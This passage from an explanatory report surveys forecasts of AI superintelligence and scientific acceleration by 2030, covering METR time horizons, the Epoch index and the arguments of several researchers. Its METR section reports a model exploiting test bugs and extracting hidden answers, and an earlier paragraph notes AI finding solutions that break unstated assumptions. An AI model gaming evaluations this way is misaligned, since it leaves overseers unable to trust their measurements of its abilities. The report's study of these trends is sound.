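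His 2026 statements are more cautious. Ta Nea's *Demis Hassabis για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that he expects a golden age of discovery to begin in 10 to 15 years and that he repeated his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In an interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that for "the next decade or so" human experts would supply the hypotheses, while AI made them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. This is in some tension with his AGI forecast. Hassabis defines AGI as having all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including the ability to invent theories, so AGI that arrived by 2030 would presumably supply hypotheses itself.

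Pushmeet Kohli, who set up Google DeepMind's AI for Science programme, gives one of the nearest dates. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), he expects AI to enable dozens of Nobel-level breakthroughs within five years. That would be a large increase on the current rate of three Nobel science prizes a year, or fifteen over that period. He also wrote that it was only a matter of time before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel notes in his case for early superintelligence that a model did so in autumn 2026.

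The most detailed argument covers technology as a whole. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. That decade would begin soon after AI matches the total research effort of humans, which they consider fairly likely within "the coming decade or two". In its newsletter summary of the paper, Forethought says the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he took human-level AI within three to five years "really quite seriously".

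| Forecast | Field | Level of claim | Condition | Due | Before 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Physics | Everything discovered | None stated | "Eventually" | No date |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Biology and medicine | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 | Powerful AI exists | 2031–2036 at the early end | No |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, March 2025 | All technology | A century of progress in ten years | AI matches human research effort | About ten years after that | Could start, not finish |
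| Hassabis, April 2025 | Medicine | End of disease | Help from AI | Around 2035 | No |
| Kohli, early 2026 | All science | Dozens of major breakthroughs | None stated | Early 2031 | Partly |
| Hassabis, February 2026 | All science | Golden age of discovery | None stated | Starts 2036–2041 | No |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Medicine | Most diseases cured | AI used at every stage of research | 2031–2036 | No |
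| Amodei, November 2026 | Medicine | Four diseases no longer major unsolved challenges | None reported | By late 2036 | Not necessarily |

### Why science might speed up so much

The world has roughly ten million working researchers, each of whom took decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI as often as its chips allow. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI researchers could run much faster than human brains, learn in parallel and pool what they learn. A single AI could spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem, or of a million years on a branch of mathematics that is five years old.

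More researchers would help only if a shortage of talent holds science back, and Amodei thinks it often does in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that AI researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often.

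The CRISPR example has the same weakness as Patel's transformer example, since both advances look overdue partly because they worked. Biologists in the 1980s would have needed laboratory work to pick CRISPR out from the many other known oddities in bacteria.

AI can also combine knowledge from fields that are rarely mastered by the same person. Kohli observes that almost no one is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, while one AI system can draw on both. Hassabis expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining fields in this way.

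Simulation could replace some of the slow work in laboratories. An average protein could fold into roughly $10^{300}$ shapes, far too many to check one by one. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 known structures to recognize plausible shapes, then used it to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins within a year. Hassabis wants to work up from simulating pairs of molecules to simulating a whole yeast cell, and eventually an entire organism. Biologists could explore ideas in the virtual cell, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in the laboratory, and then confirm the results in the laboratory.

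This plan needs data, and AlphaFold's came from decades of expensive experiments. Simulations can also mislead, and *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026) lists computer-simulated breakthroughs that did not match reality among AI's failures in science so far. Hassabis thinks that moving from laboratory research to simulation could make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient, but in February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, was still preparing for its first clinical trials.

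Robotic laboratories would let AI carry out the experiments that remain. Amodei pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them by controlling robots or instructing people. The Lawrence Berkeley and Argonne national laboratories in the United States already have automated labs that make and test materials. According to Kohli, scientists must specify a problem extremely precisely, or the AI tends to find a solution that violates an assumption they never wrote down, and this difficulty grows as such systems become more capable.

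The last part of the argument is that some problems matter far more than others because solving them opens whole new branches of research. Hassabis calls these "root node" problems. He looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding met all three conditions, and he also names fusion energy, materials and weather. If AI solved a handful of these, many fields could advance together.

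Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new materials, of which about 380,000 looked stable. Kohli's team estimated that this was worth 800 years of scientific progress, but chemists must still make the promising materials and find out what they do. The estimate therefore covers only one step in the search for new materials, and applying it to materials science as a whole would overstate the progress.

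### The century-in-a-decade estimate

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to quantify the whole argument, starting from trends in early 2025. Computing power for the largest training runs was growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms were making training about 3 times more efficient each year. Together, these increased effective compute more than tenfold a year. They assume that running an AI of a given ability gets cheaper at about the same rate, which matches a roughly tenfold yearly fall in prices. The supply of chips for running AI was also growing about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives 25 times as many AI researchers of the same ability each year.

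Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The claim that AI research effort grows 600 times faster is based on a 25-fold annual increase, which is growth of 2,400%. The difference matters little while AI contributes a tiny share of research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, it will account for most of the growth in total research effort.

Extra effort brings diminishing returns, which the authors model with a standard formula from growth economics:

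$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of technology, and the left side is its growth rate. $S$ is total research effort, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $\lambda$ is 0.75, which is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so a hundred times as much effort brings only about 32 times the progress. $\beta$ is 2.4, which makes new ideas harder to find as technology advances. With effort growing 4% a year, technology eventually grows at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

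A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate. Effort must first jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, about 21.5, and then grow 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Over ten years this comes to

$$21.5 \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620$$

If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double every year, which makes about a thousandfold increase.

In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches human research effort, and AI does not set off an accelerating loop of software improvements. Algorithms still improve by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the chips for running AI still double. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, and the formula gives more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year. Elsewhere the paper gives the conservative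 increase as ten-billion-fold, which contradicts its table, but even the lower figure is far more than the formula requires.

They also allow for shortages of equipment and physical labour. One version of the calculation treats research as 70% thinking and 30% physical work, based on labour's share of research spending. If the physical part does not grow, the thinking must grow roughly 7,000-fold. They use 10,000-fold, and the growth in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times that.

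That margin depends heavily on the choice of a formula in which more thinking can make up for missing laboratories without limit. In a footnote, the paper considers a version in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth to 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. The paper concedes that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. Its conclusion is therefore much less secure than a thousandfold margin suggests.

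### Why fast science is not finished science

The formula also sets no upper limit on technology. In the formula, ideas get harder to find but never run out, so it could produce 300 or even 3,000 years of progress without reaching an end. A century of progress also doesn't have to include every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could supply enough progress even if medicine and high-energy physics made none.

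Amodei is open to a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would solve every scientific problem almost at once, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and cells and animals take time to grow.

Solving a central problem also tends to raise new research questions. Kohli writes that AlphaFold is "not the final word" on proteins, since researchers still want to know how proteins change shape and what they do. Hassabis hopes that in 2050 people will be living in "a new golden era of scientific discovery", which would mean that science was still unfinished then. He also says that physicists have made little progress in more than fifty years on what time and gravity are, or how they fit with quantum theory. Even if AI compressed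 another century of progress at that pace into a decade, those questions might remain unanswered.

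## The case for later dates

People who doubt that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 hold different views. Some expect AI to automate all human work, but later. Others expect it to change society gradually, as electricity did, and consider "superintelligence" a poorly formed idea. Others believe that today's methods lack some essential ability. These positions partly conflict, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

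### Full automation around 2040

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to make forecasts at the research organisation Epoch AI, agrees with much of the case for early dates. He expects AI to eventually automate the economy and make it grow explosively, but he doubts whether AI can greatly speed up its own development before then. In a discussion that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance (at one point, 10–20%) of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge, and that even Erdil's figure was high enough for the world to need a plan.

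Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, so he thinks people will probably still be doing some of the world's work in 2030. He has moved his forecast much earlier since 2023.

| Forecast made | What AI would automate | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2063 |
| April 2025 | Everything people can do remotely | About 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

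The 2023 figure comes from *AI Timelines*, a discussion in which Erdil expected to wait 40 years, Kokotajlo 4, and Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, 13. The milestones in the later forecasts are at least as demanding as the first, so the change in wording does not explain why the dates moved earlier. Erdil has also become more open to an intelligence explosion. In April 2025 he gave roughly a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for several months without many more chips. He now gives a similar or higher chance of an explosion within three years.

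In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues that nobody knows how much progress AI still needs to do all remote work, because no benchmark measures it. He is responding to the many people who expect early dates because AI has come a long way in five years and little seems to be left. He considers revenue a more reliable guide, and uses that of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips.

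Erdil sets the endpoint by estimating what the world pays for work that people can do from home. The United States pays about $7.4 trillion a year for such work and makes up about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. He lowers this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

If Nvidia's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion in 2032 or 2033. But from early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take 250 years. Erdil considers that far too pessimistic. He projects a curve between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

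He expects a slowdown because other booms have slowed. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Even without a slowdown, his calculation gives a date after 2030.

This method relies on revenue, which measures how much AI people buy and can lag far behind what AI can do. Competition could also push the price of AI work far below human wages, so AI might do all remote work without its revenue ever reaching $20 trillion. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the economy than about when a laboratory will first build a superintelligence.

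Erdil also doubts that there will be enough chips to run all these AI workers. He estimates that a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips performed about $4 \times 10^{21}$, equivalent to only 4 million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about $10^{26}$ operations per second in twenty years, roughly ten times the total for all human brains. He takes this as a natural point for AI to overtake people in economic importance. But most people do not work remotely. If a tenth of the world's population did, matching their brains would take a tenth as many chips as matching everyone's.

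The comparison also assumes that AI will use computing power about as efficiently as the brain does. Erdil bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement but almost none to improve arithmetic, so computers easily beat the brain at arithmetic. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but that OpenAI's Deep Research agent was less than ten times faster at online research in 2025. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on jobs that need many skills at once.

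In early 2025, the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip, close to the world's economic output per person. That amount had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had become much more capable. Erdil said he would not be surprised if the figure fell by the end of the decade. A large rise by 2030 would suggest that AI had become much more productive than he expected.

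### Could AI research be automated first?

Kokotajlo and Patel expect AI to automate AI research long before it can do every other job. Erdil thinks they underestimate what a researcher's job involves. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he pointed out that METR's test tasks are compact and have clear scores, while researchers face huge codebases and vague instructions. A person who does well on such tests is probably a good researcher, but an AI that does may lack skills that nobody thought to test because every human has them. He adds that extra thinking cannot replace the chips and data that experiments need.

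Tamay Besiroglu gave a rougher argument in the same interview. He and Erdil had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Over about ten years, the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten factors of ten. In that time AI had gained perhaps three big abilities (playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning), or about one for every thousandfold increase. Besiroglu thought there was room for only three or four more factors of ten before data centres took up a sizeable share of the world's output. At the old rate, that would bring one more big ability, and he thought AI might still need several, such as staying coherent over very long tasks. The argument depends heavily on how one counts abilities and on the assumption that each needs a similar increase in computing power.

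In 2025 Erdil did not expect AI's algorithms to improve substantially faster until AI had already automated much of the economy. That prediction now looks doubtful, because METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR says it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI can speed up its own development well before it automates most jobs. But a doubling is still far short of the tenfold acceleration Erdil considered unlikely, so he could accept METR's estimate and still think, as he now does, that the process will probably fizzle out.

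Some of the strongest replies accept that current AI has the weaknesses Erdil describes. Kokotajlo admits that it needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but expects automated research to fix this quickly. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that neither a shortage of data nor AI that works well only in the laboratory would stop an intelligence explosion. The same discussion covers another problem Erdil raised, which is that inventions such as the transformer show their advantage only at large scale, so automated researchers with small experiment budgets might miss the best ideas.

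Another reply is that Erdil pays too little attention to AI that is much faster and smarter than any person. If nobody were cleverer than today's average person and everyone thought far more slowly, technology would presumably advance much more slowly than it does now, even with the same laboratories. By the same reasoning, AI well above human level might speed up many fields before it had automated most jobs. Erdil answers that early AI workers will not be much faster than people at most tasks. Measuring their speed on long, messy projects would help settle this.

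### The tasks Erdil and Besiroglu named

In April 2025, Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model invent a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting to a mathematician. He also found it remarkable that models that know so much had made no interesting connections between fields. AI has since made such connections, but it is less clear whether it has invented an interesting mathematical concept. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz mentions an OpenAI paper that may have built new theory instead of only solving an existing problem, but others dispute this because of earlier work they think it should have cited.

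Erdil also said AI still seemed very far from being able to play an ordinary new video game from the online shop Steam. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI finished an unfamiliar game with no guides to learn from, or if an AI company earned $500 billion. By November 2026, Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam during 2027. He also expected it to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He still kept his median for full automation at 2040, so he apparently does not treat the games as the last obstacle. A clearer sign of what would surprise him is his 2025 statement that he did not expect the AI industry's revenue to keep doubling every year for the next eight years.

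### AI as a normal technology

Besiroglu compares the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". More power mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also emphasise such changes but are more cautious. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control.

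Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods, useful products built on them, and the adoption of those products can advance at different speeds. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes are costly to adopt AI especially slowly, since they must first learn where it fails. A sudden improvement in the models would not remove these delays.

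Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence itself, because it implies a single scale of intelligence on which machines could rise far above people. People today can do far more than people in 1800 with much the same brains, because they have better tools, and AI is one of those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to ask how much power AI has to change the world, and whether people choose to give it that power. They also think many tasks leave little room for superhuman performance. For example, they do not expect AI to be much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be. A large and lasting AI lead over teams of skilled human forecasters would be evidence against their view.

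Part of this objection is easy to answer, because the AI Futures Project's test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI depends on how many remote jobs a system could automate and needs no single scale of intelligence. The point about tools is harder to answer, because a machine could outperform the teams of experts that Genewein and colleagues use for comparison, which are limited to the technology of 2010, and still add little to what people could do with the tools of 2030.

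Narayanan and Kapoor reject the concept of superintelligence, so they give no date for it. Their account implies that in 2030 most organisations will still be working out how to use AI, with people supervising it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, they agreed that a very strong form of AGI, developed and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. Both works came out before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. That result does little to weaken their view, because it is evidence of how good the methods are, not of how fast society adopts them.

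The best reply is that an AI company can adopt its own products almost at once. It doesn't need to persuade hospitals or rebuild factories before using AI to write code and run experiments. If those uses are enough to produce a superintelligence, slow adoption elsewhere would delay its effects more than its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right about the economy of 2030 even if AI companies had already built what Patel predicts.

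### Abilities that may be missing

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. By AGI he means a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. That would put AGI around 2035, with superintelligence presumably no earlier. He described the remaining problems as tractable but difficult. One of them is continual learning, the ability to keep what one learns from experience. A language model normally starts each conversation with the same fixed network, so it doesn't learn from a correction the way a new employee would.

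Karpathy had also found coding agents of little use for nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, because they kept misunderstanding its unusual design. In January 2026, he wrote that within weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents. He changed his mind about this weakness within months, but that does not show he has changed his date for AGI, because coding agents can improve a great deal without continual learning. An AI that steadily got better at an unfamiliar job over several months, as people do, would address his objection more directly.

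Forecasters who think AI lacks some abilities do not always predict a late date. Demis Hassabis also thinks AI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", perhaps in continual learning or memory. But *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, from Faster, Please!, reports that in 2026 he still expected AGI in "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year". He and Karpathy agree on much of what is missing and differ mostly on how long it will take to develop.

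Patel spent a year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn limits its usefulness, and he still thinks so. But he now believes that AI can automate AI research without learning well, and then help to invent better ways for AI to learn. This is the strongest reply to Karpathy, but it fails if doing AI research well requires learning on the job. A researcher who forgot the lessons of last month's failed experiments would waste a lot of computing power, although written notes might make up for some of this.

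**Models of the physical world.** Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. The total is about $10^{14}$ bytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that learns from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions and uses those predictions to plan.

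In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that a language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations, which weakens his claim about what models can learn from text. Their success is weaker evidence about robots, because describing what happens to a cup is much easier than clearing a table without breaking one.

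His dates are also less distant than his criticism of language models might suggest. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and might well take much longer. On that view AGI by 2030 is possible but would need a new kind of system. In arguing against language models, he often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt. A robot that ran on a language model and learned unfamiliar chores that quickly would be strong evidence against his position.

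Paul Christiano's reply does not depend on robots. He told Patel that an AI trained entirely in a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. The AI Futures Project's milestones also concern research and remote jobs. LeCun could therefore be right that language models understand physical objects poorly, and AI could still outperform experts at computer work.

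**Reliable reasoning.** Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks fail in unpredictable ways when a problem differs from their training data. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), he rejected recent statements by Sam Altman and Elon Musk that the singularity had arrived. He noted that some employers who had cut jobs because of AI were hiring people again, and that people could still shut the systems down. He also wrote that the singularity is supposed to be a step beyond AI that can do anything an expert can.

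These are arguments about the present, and many people who expect early dates would accept most of them. The disagreement is about whether unreliable systems can do AI research. An AI that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be useful where checking is quick, but much less so where each check takes weeks.

In 2022, Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. He proposed five tests: explaining a film, explaining a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI passed any three, but he did not take the bet. The proof test looks much less safe for Marcus than it did in 2022, now that AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem. The cooking test is probably his safest, but AI could fail it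 and still pass the other four.

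## How far current trends can run by 2030

Erdil reached a late date by extending the growth of Nvidia's revenue. Forecasters who expect earlier dates more often extend measures of what AI can do, especially METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the simplest argument for 2030 because it doesn't depend on any theory of how AI research works, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that some point on it corresponds to superintelligence.

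### How METR measures time horizons

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task several times. A two-hour horizon means that an AI has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

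METR finds this point by fitting a curve to each model's results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs and $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of success. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the results. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$.

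A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a $\beta$ of about 0.6, which gives it a horizon of 12 hours at 50% but 70 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure matters more to anyone who can't easily check the work.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the time horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview from April has the highest, at 17.4 hours for 50% success (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours) and 3.1 hours for 80% success. When METR added this model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

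### The tasks are running out

The measurements are unreliable at that length because METR has few tasks hard enough to test the best models. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30.

With so little data on long tasks, small changes in the analysis can have large effects on the estimated horizon. In a March 2026 analysis, METR found that leaving out tasks with public solutions cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. The same analysis tested the effect of counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter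 curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these numbers robust. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used only five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

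METR published a broader update in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

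### Where the time horizon would be in 2030

The doubling time depends on which models are included. METR's January figures were 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Its later fit for models released since 2023 gives 129 days, a little over four months.

METR judged that AI companies' best internal models probably had 50% horizons of at least 16 hours and 80% horizons of three to four hours in February and March 2026. The table below starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of March 2026, and extends the trends 45 months to the end of 2029. A month is 167 working hours and a year is 2,000.

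| Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2029 | 80% horizon at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1,400 hours, or 8 months | 260 hours, or 6 to 7 weeks |
| 4 months | 39,000 hours, or 19 years | 7,300 hours, or 3.7 years |
| 89 days | 690,000 hours, or about 350 years | 130,000 hours, or 65 years |

The doubling time matters much more than the starting point. The two ends of the confidence interval for Mythos Preview are 2.7 doublings apart, which shifts any forecast date by about 11 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes the 2029 horizon 28 times as long.

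Kokotajlo's spring 2026 threshold for the Automated Coder was an 80% horizon of one working year. The horizon would reach that length in about May 2029 if it kept doubling every four months, and in late 2031 if it doubled every seven. His median forecast was mid-2028, earlier than either date, partly because the AI Futures Model allows doublings to speed up. The trend alone therefore makes this coding milestone plausible by 2030, but not certain.

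There are reasons to think the trend could speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so companies could expand it quickly. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending.

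The argument for faster growth is that long tasks may all need much the same skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common view that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. One of his readers objects that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a project with a million lines of code.

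So far, time horizons have grown faster than METR originally forecast. In its 2025 paper, METR extended the trend of doubling every seven months and projected a horizon of one working month in 2030. The horizon had reached 16 hours by March 2026, and even if it doubles only every seven months from there, it will reach one working month in early 2028.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer must be able to score the tasks, that they involve no other people or agents, and that mistakes seldom do lasting harm. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

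Companies have started to publish data on real work. *Research acceleration* estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If METR's 50% horizon on benchmark tasks doubled every four months from 16 hours in March, it would reach about 54 hours by October.

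In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He is right about the level of capability. If OpenAI's two success rates lie on a curve like METR's, the 50% horizon on its real research tasks was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is roughly a twenty-fifth of the horizon on the benchmark trend.

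The growth rate is less clearly a problem for early forecasts. On this rough calculation, the horizon on real work doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than on METR's benchmark. At 80% success, Naam reports much slower growth than the charts predict, which would mean that reliability is lagging. If the five-month doubling continued, agents would have a 50% horizon of about two and a half working months on OpenAI's research tasks at the end of 2029. Such agents would be extremely useful, but a person would still have to break large projects into parts and combine the results.

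### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not rely on one set of tasks. In spring 2026 it combined 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. A simple average would not work, because companies test different models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

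$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As long as enough models have benchmarks in common, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

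According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. Two high scores are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, although Anthropic's internal version of the index also shows an acceleration.

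At 14 points a year, the best score would reach about 218 by the end of 2029. That gain of 44 points would be a little over twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At the older rate of 6 points a year, the score would be about 193.

### Why neither scale has a mark for superintelligence

A score of 218 would be hard to interpret. The index takes its fixed points from two AI models, so no score on it represents the best human, let alone something far above. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*: an extra point on such a scale, unlike an extra degree on a thermometer, need not always represent the same increase. Benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Real progress could therefore be speeding up or slowing down even if the index rises in a straight line.

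Very long time horizons are hard to interpret. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR observes that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one entirely alone. METR's tasks don't distinguish between the two because none includes a conversation with a person.

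The same note mentions a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because an AI that can do everything people can would succeed at tasks of any length that people can complete. The scale would then end at human level and couldn't measure superintelligence. An AI can also have a very long horizon in one field and a short one in another. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

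Even the 19-year horizon in the table would thus be a forecast about software work. A further argument is needed to conclude from it that AI will be much better than the best humans at virtually everything. One such argument is Patel's claim that automated research would soon produce general ability.

### Computing power and electricity

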